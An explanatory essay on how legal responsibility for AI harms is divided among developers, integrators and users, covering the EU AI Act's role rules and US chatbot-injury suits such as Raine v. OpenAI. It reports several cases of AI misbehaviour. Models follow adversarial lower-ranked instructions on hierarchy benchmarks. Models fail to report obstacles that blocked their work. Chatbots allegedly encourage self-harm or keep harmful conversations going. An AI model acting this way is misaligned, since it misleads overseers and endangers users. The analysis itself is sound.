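An obvious rule is that whoever sets a behaviour is responsible for it. Anthropic's constitution comes close to this rule in saying that operators who accept the usage policy take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. OpenAI's service terms apply the rule to custom versions of ChatGPT (GPTs). For example, a teacher who writes instructions for a GPT and shares it with her class is "solely responsible" for output based on those instructions.

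The rule works well for the tutor's manner. If the firm tells the model to praise pupils whatever they say, and the model praises a pupil for not eating, the firm should answer for its bad instruction. But if the firm wrote only "be encouraging about schoolwork" and the model still praised the pupil's willpower, the firm could neither have switched off the protection that failed nor repaired it inside the model. Judged by control, the developer bears most of the responsibility for that reply, although the firm still answers for the missing staff alert. The indemnity in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement could make the firm pay in either case. OpenAI's usage policy also prohibits using its services to promote unhealthy dieting to minors, so OpenAI could try to describe its own model's reply as the customer's breach.

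### How well the ranking holds

Nothing outside the model enforces the ranking of instructions. The model receives one long text with markers showing who wrote each part, and training makes it more likely to follow the part with higher authority. When instructions conflict, the model can therefore follow the wrong one.

*IHEval* (Zhihan Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, has 3,538 test cases across nine tasks, some with instructions that agree and others with instructions that conflict. Every model tested did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. Those models are now several generations old.

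*IH-Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI, reports better results from training exercises in which a higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model break it, and a short program checks whether the model followed the rule. After this training, GPT-5 Mini followed the ranking in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. No integrator could have achieved this by rewriting a system prompt, so how well an integrator's instructions hold depends heavily on how much effort the developer puts into training.

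A failure rate of about one in 17 is still high for a tutor. The rate in ordinary homework sessions should be much lower because these benchmarks include deliberate attacks, and newer models may do better. But teenagers who want finished essays will also make many deliberate attacks, and a pupil who fails once can try again.

Developers can fairly argue that integrators should bear some responsibility, because no component is perfect and a firm that knows the failure rate can add its own filters and supervision. But this assumes that the integrator can find out how its product fails. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and appropriate, yet its usage policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. Anthropic's policy prohibits deliberately bypassing guardrails without prior authorisation.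 OpenAI does allow customers to evaluate its models, and neither company is likely to punish a firm for checking its own product, but a cautious firm would still ask before paying someone to spend a week trying to break it.

### A repair that stays in one product

Developers can also correct a model's fault by adding instructions in one product, but the fix does not apply when the model is used elsewhere. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions there.

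Customers who use Codex get those instructions, but a firm that calls the same models from its own product has to supply its own. Suppose a pupil uploads a photograph of a worksheet to a tutoring app, the upload fails, and the app guesses the wording of question 4 and explains it. The pupil then revises the wrong topic and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

To prevent this, the firm has to read the developer's announcements closely whenever it changes model, so that it learns about the fault. It then has to write an instruction telling the model to report missing or unreadable files, and test it on failed uploads in its own product, because wording that works for a coding agent may not work for a tutor. Better still, its own software can check whether the file arrived and show the pupil an error message, without relying on the model. That works for uploads, but not for a problem that only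 the model can detect, such as a page of handwriting it cannot read.

The May 2025 agreement gives the firm little help with this. OpenAI must notify customers when an update materially reduces what the services can do, but a model becoming worse at admitting problems may not count as such a reduction. OpenAI also promises that the services will broadly match their documentation, but a fault mentioned in the documentation would not break that promise.

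A fair division would require the developer to publish the fault, the instructions that reduced it and the test that detected it, since it already has all three. The integrator could then reasonably be held responsible for failing to adapt them. If the developer publishes only that a repair exists, thousands of customers have to work it out themselves, and the smallest are the least likely to succeed.

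### When the developer gives the model away

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's 2024 survey did this with their main models. Many attach a licence that lists prohibited uses, much like a usage policy. For example, the Technology Innovation Institute's licence for Falcon 180B bans using the model to harm minors.

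If the tutor firm runs such a model on its own servers, the licence still applies, but the developer no longer sees the pupils' questions. The developer cannot monitor for misuse, close an account or replace a faulty version. The firm can also retrain the model and remove protections that an API customer could not remove. Klyman notes that nobody had tested the legality of enforcing one widely used family of these licences, and that few people are paid to enforce them. He still expects clear restrictions to deter some misuse, because most companies are not bad actors and may follow the rules anyway.

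If the firm runs its own model, it has some control that it lacks under an API contract. For example, it can keep a version it has tested for as long as it likes. But it must also find and repair the model's faults itself, and no developer monitors the traffic for problems that its twelve employees miss.

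## How the EU AI Act assigns duties and when they change hands

The firm offering the homework tutor and the model's developer can divide costs almost however they like, but they have much less freedom over their duties under the EU's AI Act, which regulators enforce according to each company's role. Compensation for an injured pupil is mainly a matter for product liability law, and the Act does not settle who owes it.

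### Who owes what

As Teichmann explains, Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they designed and tested a model, and to give the firms that build on it information about its abilities and limits. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

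A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply, and part of it covers responsibility inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer of a systemic-risk model must assign responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and checking that the arrangements are adequate. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements could matter a good deal in a large company, where a safety team may find a problem but have no authority to delay a launch. Signing the code gives a developer only limited legal protection because, under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Slaughter and May, *The EU AI Act*, law firm briefing, 2026).

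Providers of high-risk systems have the longest list of duties, under Article 16. The requirements include managing risks, controlling data quality, writing technical documentation, designing the system so that people can oversee it, and making it accurate and robust (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements that it can often carry out itself. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the authorities.

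Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties than providers. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, train the staff who oversee the system, check that their input data is relevant, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it poses a risk. Under Article 27, some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess how the system affects people's fundamental rights.

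Private users have no duties as deployers. The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes anyone using a system for a "personal non-professional activity". A pupil who uses a chatbot for homework therefore has none of these duties, although the chatbot's consumer terms would make her responsible for everything it told her. A teacher who marks essays on a personal chatbot account is not excluded, because marking is professional work regardless of who pays for the account.

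The homework tutor probably falls outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude tutoring systems that give pupils feedback without contributing to their grades. The Act's strictest rules would therefore cover a system that grades a pupil's work, but probably not a tutor that praises her for skipping meals. Even if the high-risk rules had already applied in October, the school would not have breached Article 26 when its log reviewer went on sick leave and nobody took over. The tutor firm would not need a conformity assessment either. Its main duty under the Act would be transparency, such as making sure pupils know they are dealing with AI.

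### When the duties apply

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as inferring pupils' emotions without a medical or safety reason | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Document general-purpose models and inform the firms that build on them (Article 53) | Model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
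| Pay any fines the Commission imposes for breaching the model rules | Model developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for listed uses such as grading (Article 16) | Providers | 2 December 2027 |
| Supervise high-risk systems in listed uses (Articles 26 and 27) | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
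| Meet the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

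For sixteen months, then, the Commission can fine the developer of a model for poor documentation, while a firm that sells an essay grader built on that model has no high-risk duties. The Act also exempts older high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly, but under the European Commission's draft, those intended for public authorities, probably including a state school's grader, must comply by 2 August 2030.

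### Three ways to become a provider

Suppose a firm is the provider of a purpose-built essay grader, which it sells to schools and has put through a conformity assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the amended text, describes how someone else can become its provider.

The simplest way for a provider's duties to pass to another organisation is rebranding. If a group of private schools puts its own name on an AI grader, the group becomes the provider, even if it changes nothing in the software. Article 25 lets the group and the original provider agree by contract that the latter keeps the duties, but only in cases of rebranding.

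A school also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the grader. A modification is substantial if the firm did not foresee it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the grader was assessed. Retraining the grader on the school's own old essays might qualify, because it could change how the grader treats pupils who write in a second language.

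Schnurr describes a similar case, in which a retailer buys a system for ranking job applicants, then uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. He considers this likely to be a substantial modification. He finds the case harder to classify if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings, although that can also change the risks.

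By choosing how broadly to assess its product, the first provider can influence who pays later costs before any school has bought it. Schools have some freedom to adapt a grader that was assessed for history and English essays at every level, but if the provider assessed it for only one English exam, any school that wants more may have to pay for a new assessment.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the technology, by giving an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In Schnurr's example, a company uses a general chatbot through an API to rank CVs, which makes it the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool.

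In all three cases, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more concrete by requiring the first provider, where relevant, to supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. For an essay grader, this might include a warning that it gives long essays higher marks than they deserve and a test account the school could use to check for this problem.

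The new provider may have to ask for this help. According to Schnurr, the Act does not seem to require someone who modifies a system to notify the original provider, and a company with many API customers cannot watch everything they do. The original provider can also protect its trade secrets, and nobody has yet settled how much it may withhold for that reason.

Under a separate rule, suppliers whose products go into a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and assistance the provider needs. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models. Article 25 itself sets no penalty. In March 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the European Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to model developers and make breaches punishable.

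### How one sentence can remove the duty to help

If the first provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, it does not have to help the new provider. One sentence in a usage policy could do this, such as "You may not use this service for any purpose that the AI Act classifies as high-risk." If a school ignores that sentence and becomes the provider of a grading system, the first provider does not have to give it documentation, a list of failure modes or access for testing.

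The exception is fair to a developer that really does not want its chatbot to grade pupils, since it should not have to prepare compliance files for customers who disregard its rules. But it also rewards a developer for banning a use on paper and doing little to prevent it, while a competitor that openly permits grading and tries to make it safe takes on more work.

Existing usage policies may not be clear enough to justify a developer's refusal to help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's human-review rules seem to permit grading and similar uses if the customer meets their conditions. The European Commission's draft says human review does not make a grading system any less high-risk. On the wording of these rules alone, either company would have a weak argument for refusing.

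A developer that bans high-risk uses may still be the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system is high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. For example, a company's chatbot could be high-risk if its terms ban grading but its advertising shows a teacher using it to mark essays. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many general-purpose providers explicitly advertise their products for sensitive areas such as recruitment and public-sector decisions.

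The draft covers the classification of systems and leaves open whether the exception to the duty to help requires the same consistency. Schnurr identifies further gaps. Nobody has specified where the ban must appear or whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. It is also unclear whether a company exempt from the duty to help its successor must still make a written agreement as a supplier, since the rule on suppliers has no similar exception.

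### A school grades essays with a chatbot

Suppose the school finds the purpose-built grader too expensive, so the head of history pastes essays into a general chatbot on the school's account and asks for a mark out of 20. The marks count for a fifth of each pupil's final grade.

This is a high-risk use under the European Commission's draft. The draft separates summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which is meant to help the pupil improve. If the same chatbot only commented on first drafts, the use would not be high-risk. But a learning tool can easily become high-risk. One of the draft's high-risk examples is a learning assistant that writes a report with grades at the end of each unit, because teachers use those reports when they decide final grades.

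The draft exempts some tools that have only a minor role in assessment, such as a program that averages marks a teacher has already given or one that checks an exam paper for ambiguous wording. A chatbot that proposes the marks does much more than this. The exemptions also don't cover systems that profile pupils, and the Commission expects many educational systems to do so.

Who the provider is depends partly on what the developer told its customers. If the developer promoted the chatbot for marking, or did not consistently exclude high-risk uses, it would probably be the provider under the draft guidelines. The school would then be a deployer and would have to supervise the marking and keep the logs.

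If the developer did consistently exclude grading, the school appears to be the new provider, because it gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It would then have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's, and the developer could refuse to help.

The school could also argue that it did not modify the chatbot's intended purpose. The provider specifies that purpose, and the draft guidelines distinguish it from foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside it. Someone who types essays into a chat window may therefore be misusing the chatbot rather than changing its purpose. Slaughter and May ask whether using a system for a new high-risk purpose is enough to modify its intended purpose, and find little guidance.

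If merely using a system for grading does not make a school its provider, the school could grade pupils with a system that has no high-risk provider. A court might well reject that result, since pupils would lose the protections that the Act attaches to grading. But making every such user a provider would go too far. Schnurr describes university teachers who use a chatbot to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the answers by hand. A low threshold for becoming a provider might make their university the provider of a high-risk system.

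The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Its classification guidelines were still a draft in September 2026, and the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

If the school becomes the provider, it could carry out some of the provider's duties. It can write down what the chatbot is for, decide which teachers review the marks, and compare the chatbot's marks with those that teachers gave to 200 essays last year. But it cannot describe the model's training data or correct how the model judges an argument. If the developer replaces the model over half-term, the school may also lose access to the version it tested.

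Slaughter and May see "a degree of legal fiction" in treating a user as a provider when many of the duties assume knowledge or control that the user lacks. Documentation and test access from the developer would reduce the problem, although someone at the school would still have to understand them. From December 2027, the school would probably have to either stop using the chatbot for marks that count or buy a grader from a firm that accepts the provider's role. This may be good for pupils, but it is harsh on a school that learns of its new role only after a parent complains.

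### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

A firm can also become the provider of a general-purpose model by fine-tuning one, which means training it further on new examples. The Act does not specify how much further training this takes, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines do. Under the guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick.

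Few small firms will come anywhere near this. Suppose the tutor firm downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, which the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the firm fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of tutoring conversations, it uses about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so the original developer remains the model's provider. Teichmann explains that even a firm that crossed the threshold would mainly have to document its own changes and could rely on the original documentation for the rest.

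The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the size of the training run, not its effect on the model. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards with little computing power. If the tutor firm's 50 million tokens taught the model to agree with whatever pupils said, the model might become worse at responding to distress, yet the firm would still be far below the threshold. Slaughter and May note that the Commission itself calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

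A firm below the threshold may still have duties for its product. If it fine-tunes a model inside an essay grader that has already passed a conformity assessment, it may have substantially modified the grader, however little computing power it used. It could then take on a full set of duties for the grader, even though it has none for the model.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, explains why firms that modify AI models are hard to regulate. They can make a model more capable or remove its protections, which can defeat rules that apply only to the original developer. But these firms are numerous and varied, and their number is growing quickly. Regulating each one directly could be impractical and could discourage useful products.

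The GovAI paper considers requiring the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make, and predicts that some such rules will be necessary. It also allows for direct rules on downstream firms that could still raise risks to an unacceptable level, though these rules may affect how much the original developer spends on safety.

Restrictions by the original developer seem most practical when fine-tuning happens on its own servers, where it can inspect the training examples and test the result. They offer little protection once a firm has downloaded the weights. A threshold based on effects, such as whether the modified model now answers dangerous requests that the original refused, would catch more harmful changes, but it would also require thousands of small firms to run safety tests, including many that only wanted to change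 a model's tone.

### The case from control and foreseeability

Teichmann defends dividing duties by role mainly on the ground that people should be responsible for what they control. Only the developer can choose the training data and build in the safeguards, but it cannot ensure from outside that a teacher checks the marks, which is the school's decision. Teichmann uses the same principle to explain why the Act relaxes some duties for developers who release their models openly and so give up direct control over how others use them.

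His argument from foreseeability is similar. A developer can predict that a language model will sometimes produce disinformation or help someone write malware, whoever the customer is. The developer is less likely to predict that one school will use the model's marks to decide who may take advanced physics, which the school knows because it makes that decision.

Giving one company the main responsibility before a product goes on sale can also avoid duplicated work, as Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) accept in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. Without such a rule, forty schools might each pay to test the same essay grader, or each assume that another school had done so.

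These arguments work well for the purpose-built grader, whose provider chose its purpose and can change its design. They are less convincing when a school repurposes a chatbot. The school can best foresee the use, but the developer controls most of what determines the quality of the marks. Article 25 gives the duties to the school and relies on the developer's help to make up for the school's lack of control. If a sentence in the usage policy removes that help, the school is responsible for a system it cannot inspect or repair.

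### Incidents that need not travel along the chain

Meyers and colleagues find a gap in the Act's duties after a product goes on sale. Developers of models without systemic risk have no monitoring duties comparable to those for systemic-risk models. The Act also doesn't require these developers and the firms or deployers using their models to share information about serious incidents with one another.

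If the homework tutor ran on such a model, the Act would not require the firm to tell the model's developer that a pupil had gone to hospital after the tutor praised her for not eating. If the developer found out, it would have no duty to warn the other tutoring firms that use the model. The authorities might still hear of the problem, because EU market surveillance rules require providers to report suspected risks to them. A contract could also require the firm to tell the developer.

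Meyers and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have left out these duties to limit the burden on companies and to give responsibility to those with better information. But the firm knows more about the incident, and only the developer can retrain the model. A short report from the firm to the developer would add little to that burden. Meyers and colleagues propose standard reporting formats and a system for sharing incidents across industries, with safeguards for trade secrets. They want industry to develop much of this. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, which may be relevant to that preference, though anyone can check whether the Act omits these duties.

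Even where the high-risk rules apply, a change to one system can cause a problem in another without anyone changing roles. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm system sets its threshold partly from the risk score. The scoring system's provider then releases a routine update that makes scores more accurate for elderly patients. Its conformity assessment allowed for such updates, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its provider tested it on, and it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

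### Agents whose purpose emerges in use

AI agents, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, create a further difficulty for Article 25. Its rule on changes of purpose assumes that someone decided to make the change. Suppose a school administrator asks an agent to "sort out next year's maths groups", expecting a timetable. The agent looks up old test results, ranks the pupils and puts each one in an advanced or a basic group. Assessing which level of education a pupil should receive is a high-risk use, but neither the administrator nor the agent's provider chose it.

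Schnurr thinks the change-of-purpose rule is poorly suited to cases like this. The European Commission's draft treats a set of linked agents as one high-risk system if their actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. That would stop a company from splitting a grading tool into several harmless-looking parts. But the draft does not identify a responsible provider when nobody intended the purpose.

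Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond Article 25. In their view, the Act assumes that people can define a system's boundaries when they deploy it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clear role. They illustrate the problem with Anthropic's experiments in which its model Claude ran a small vending business. In 2025 an improved version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic's offices than the first attempt. But at the Wall Street Journal's offices the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

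That experiment shows that an agent's good results in one workplace may not carry over to another where different people give the orders. Current models are more capable than the ones it tested, and a single vending business can't establish how often agents fail. A provider can test a school agent thoroughly before sale and still not know which records a particular school will let it open, or what the staff will ask it to do. The school knows both, but if the agent's documents don't describe it as high-risk, the school may have no reason to think that Article 26 applies.

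## How courts treat misuse defences and disclaimers

Breaches of the AI Act can lead to fines, but a pupil harmed by the tutor will usually have to sue to recover her losses. The company may point to its terms and argue that she used the service in a forbidden way or agreed to bear the risk herself. Most of the lawsuits testing these arguments are American and at an early stage, so the facts are still largely allegations.

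### Where a broken rule enters a claim

An injured person can sue in negligence, in strict liability for a defective product, or both. For strict liability, she has to show that the product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and that this caused her injury. A breach of the terms of use does not automatically defeat either claim, but a company can rely on the breach, or on the terms themselves, at several points in its defence.

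| Step | The company's argument | The usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The user agreed to bear the risk | This works only against people the contract binds |
| Defect | The terms warned of the danger | A warning may not excuse a design that the company could have made safer |
| Foreseeability | Nobody could expect a use that the terms forbid | The ban suggests that the company did expect it |
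| Causation | The forbidden use caused the harm | Harm can have more than one cause |
| The user's own fault | The user was careless to break the rules | This usually reduces the award without ending the claim |

Foreseeability is the main obstacle to a misuse defence. US courts have held since the late 1960s that car makers must design for crashes, because crashes are predictable even though they are not a car's intended use. California's standard jury instruction on misuse requires the manufacturer to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the only cause of the harm.

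The user's own fault is a more promising argument, because it can reduce what a company pays even if the company loses the case. Suppose a jury values a family's loss of their fifteen-year-old daughter's companionship at $10 million and attributes 40% of the fault to a chatbot company. In California the company would normally pay $4 million, since each defendant pays only its own share of such losses. Joint and several liability still applies to financial losses, such as medical bills. The jury would have to judge the daughter by the care expected of someone of her age and experience, so it might attribute very little of the fault to her.

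### Whom the terms bind

When a pupil uses a chatbot to mock a classmate, the classmate has not agreed to the chatbot company's terms, so a $100 damages cap in those terms does not limit her claim. The company can still argue that the pupil caused the harm, but it has to do so under ordinary liability law.

When a user dies, her family may have two claims. A survival claim is the one she could have brought herself. It passes to her estate, subject to most of the defences she would have faced, including those based on any contract she made. A wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives and covers their own loss. California courts generally do not force relatives to arbitrate a wrongful death claim just because the user had agreed to arbitration. They have been more willing to let her valid waiver of negligence defeat the relatives' claim.

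Minors' contracts are weaker still. In California, a minor can withdraw from most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if she dies in that period, her heirs can withdraw for her. A family could therefore cancel the damages cap and the waiver along with the rest of the agreement. But in 2012 a federal judge in Illinois held young Facebook users to the site's choice of court because they had kept using the site. Withdrawal also doesn't change what the user saw, so a company could still use an on-screen warning as evidence that the user knew of a danger.

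Companies other than the developer may be unable to rely on the developer's terms. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration. However, that dispute concerned OpenAI's cloud computing arrangements, and nobody had suffered an injury.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

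Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued that August in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within months, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice, and offered to draft a suicide note.

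The parents blame this on the product's design, citing its memory for intimate details, its human-like manner, and its tendency to affirm whatever users feel and to keep conversations going. They also allege that OpenAI cut short safety testing to release the model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, and that the company's systems tracked Adam's decline but never stopped the conversations.

The parents' complaint contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one based on defective design and the other on failure to warn, and two more are for negligence on the same grounds. The other three are a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful death claim and a survival claim. The defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

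OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reported that the company attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI noted that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, and cited a provision under which users agree not to rely on output as their only source of truth.

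OpenAI also disputed causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described several years of risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, from before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) summarises a statement in which OpenAI said he had also told the chatbot that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

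The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing". In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, he said that OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, even accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work. OpenAI replied that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either account.

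"Unauthorised" and "unforeseeable" are very different defences, although OpenAI lists them together. Its terms may well make a conversation about self-harm unauthorised, but it is hard to call such a conversation unforeseeable when OpenAI wrote a rule about it and trained the model to respond with crisis resources. The 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

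The provision about relying on output fits the case poorly because it addresses wrong answers, while the parents mainly complain about encouragement and about information that may have been accurate. OpenAI's evidence on causation seems stronger. Many US courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions, and a history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to isolate what the chatbot contributed. But the parents do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. In California, it is generally enough that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor.

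### Thirty-three cases before one judge

Other families sued OpenAI in several California courts, and seven sets of plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with the Raines'. They predicted in their petition that OpenAI would raise the same defences in every case, and noted that appeal courts had said very little about chatbots. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026 and coordinated twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431 (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

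OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. Until then, OpenAI could not ask the court to reject the complaints on legal grounds, which is often how a court first decides whether a theory such as product liability applies.

Plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question in dispute and mentioned no decision on it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same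 day, likewise described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

One of the newer cases would test the misuse defence differently. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and questions about faith. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas that he had not asked for. When Mathias later expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot allegedly kept the conversation going. If a court accepts this account, OpenAI could still argue that the later questions broke its rules, but it would have to explain why the user should be held responsible for a subject that its own model had steered him towards.

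### Product or service

OpenAI argues in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service, and strict product liability does not normally apply to services. If OpenAI wins this point, the families could still pursue their negligence claims, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service also affects how much OpenAI's terms protect it. US product liability law generally disregards disclaimers and waivers when a new product physically injures someone. If ChatGPT is a product, these clauses, which appear in most AI consumer terms, may therefore offer little defence against a strict liability claim. If it is a service, OpenAI could rely on them more, subject to the rules on minors and on grossly unfair contracts.

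National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that courts had already split over earlier online platforms. In October 2023, a California state judge rejected product liability claims against social media companies but allowed negligence claims to continue. A month later, a federal judge in California compared individual features, such as parental controls, with ordinary products and let some of the product claims proceed. Neither ruling binds Judge Schulman, though OpenAI can cite the first and the families the second.

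The best-known decision on a chatbot comes from Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with the company's founders and Google. In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims.

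Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that a court taking this approach asks whether a design behaves like something product liability law already regulates. A missing age check could therefore be a defect, as could a design that reinforces whatever a user says, but a single offensive sentence probably could not.

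This line would be hard to draw for the homework tutor. The reply praising a pupil's willpower consists of words, so the companies would call it content. Her lawyers would say it came from a model that misses distress in long conversations, inside an app with no alert for staff. The lawyers' description is more accurate, because the developer knew about the weakness before the conversation began. But if lawyers can redescribe almost any bad answer as a design fault, the exclusion for ideas will protect very little speech.

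Judge Conway also said that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's outputs as speech under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. This left the company free to argue the point again. Tech Justice Law Project, a group that helped bring the case, goes further than the ruling when it summarises it as finding that the outputs are not protected speech.

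The judge's decision about Google matters most for companies that supply models to others. Garcia alleged that Google helped create the technology behind the app, and the judge allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. In general, a component maker is liable if its part is defective, or if it took a substantial role in building the part into a defective product. If another firm sells a tutor built on a model that misses signs of distress, the model's developer could face the first kind of claim. If the model was sound and the firm's instructions caused the harm, the developer would have a much better defence.

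On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Garcia would therefore still have had to prove a defect and show that it caused her son's death. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms, so she never had to prove her claims and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

### When the injured person never used the chatbot

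A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

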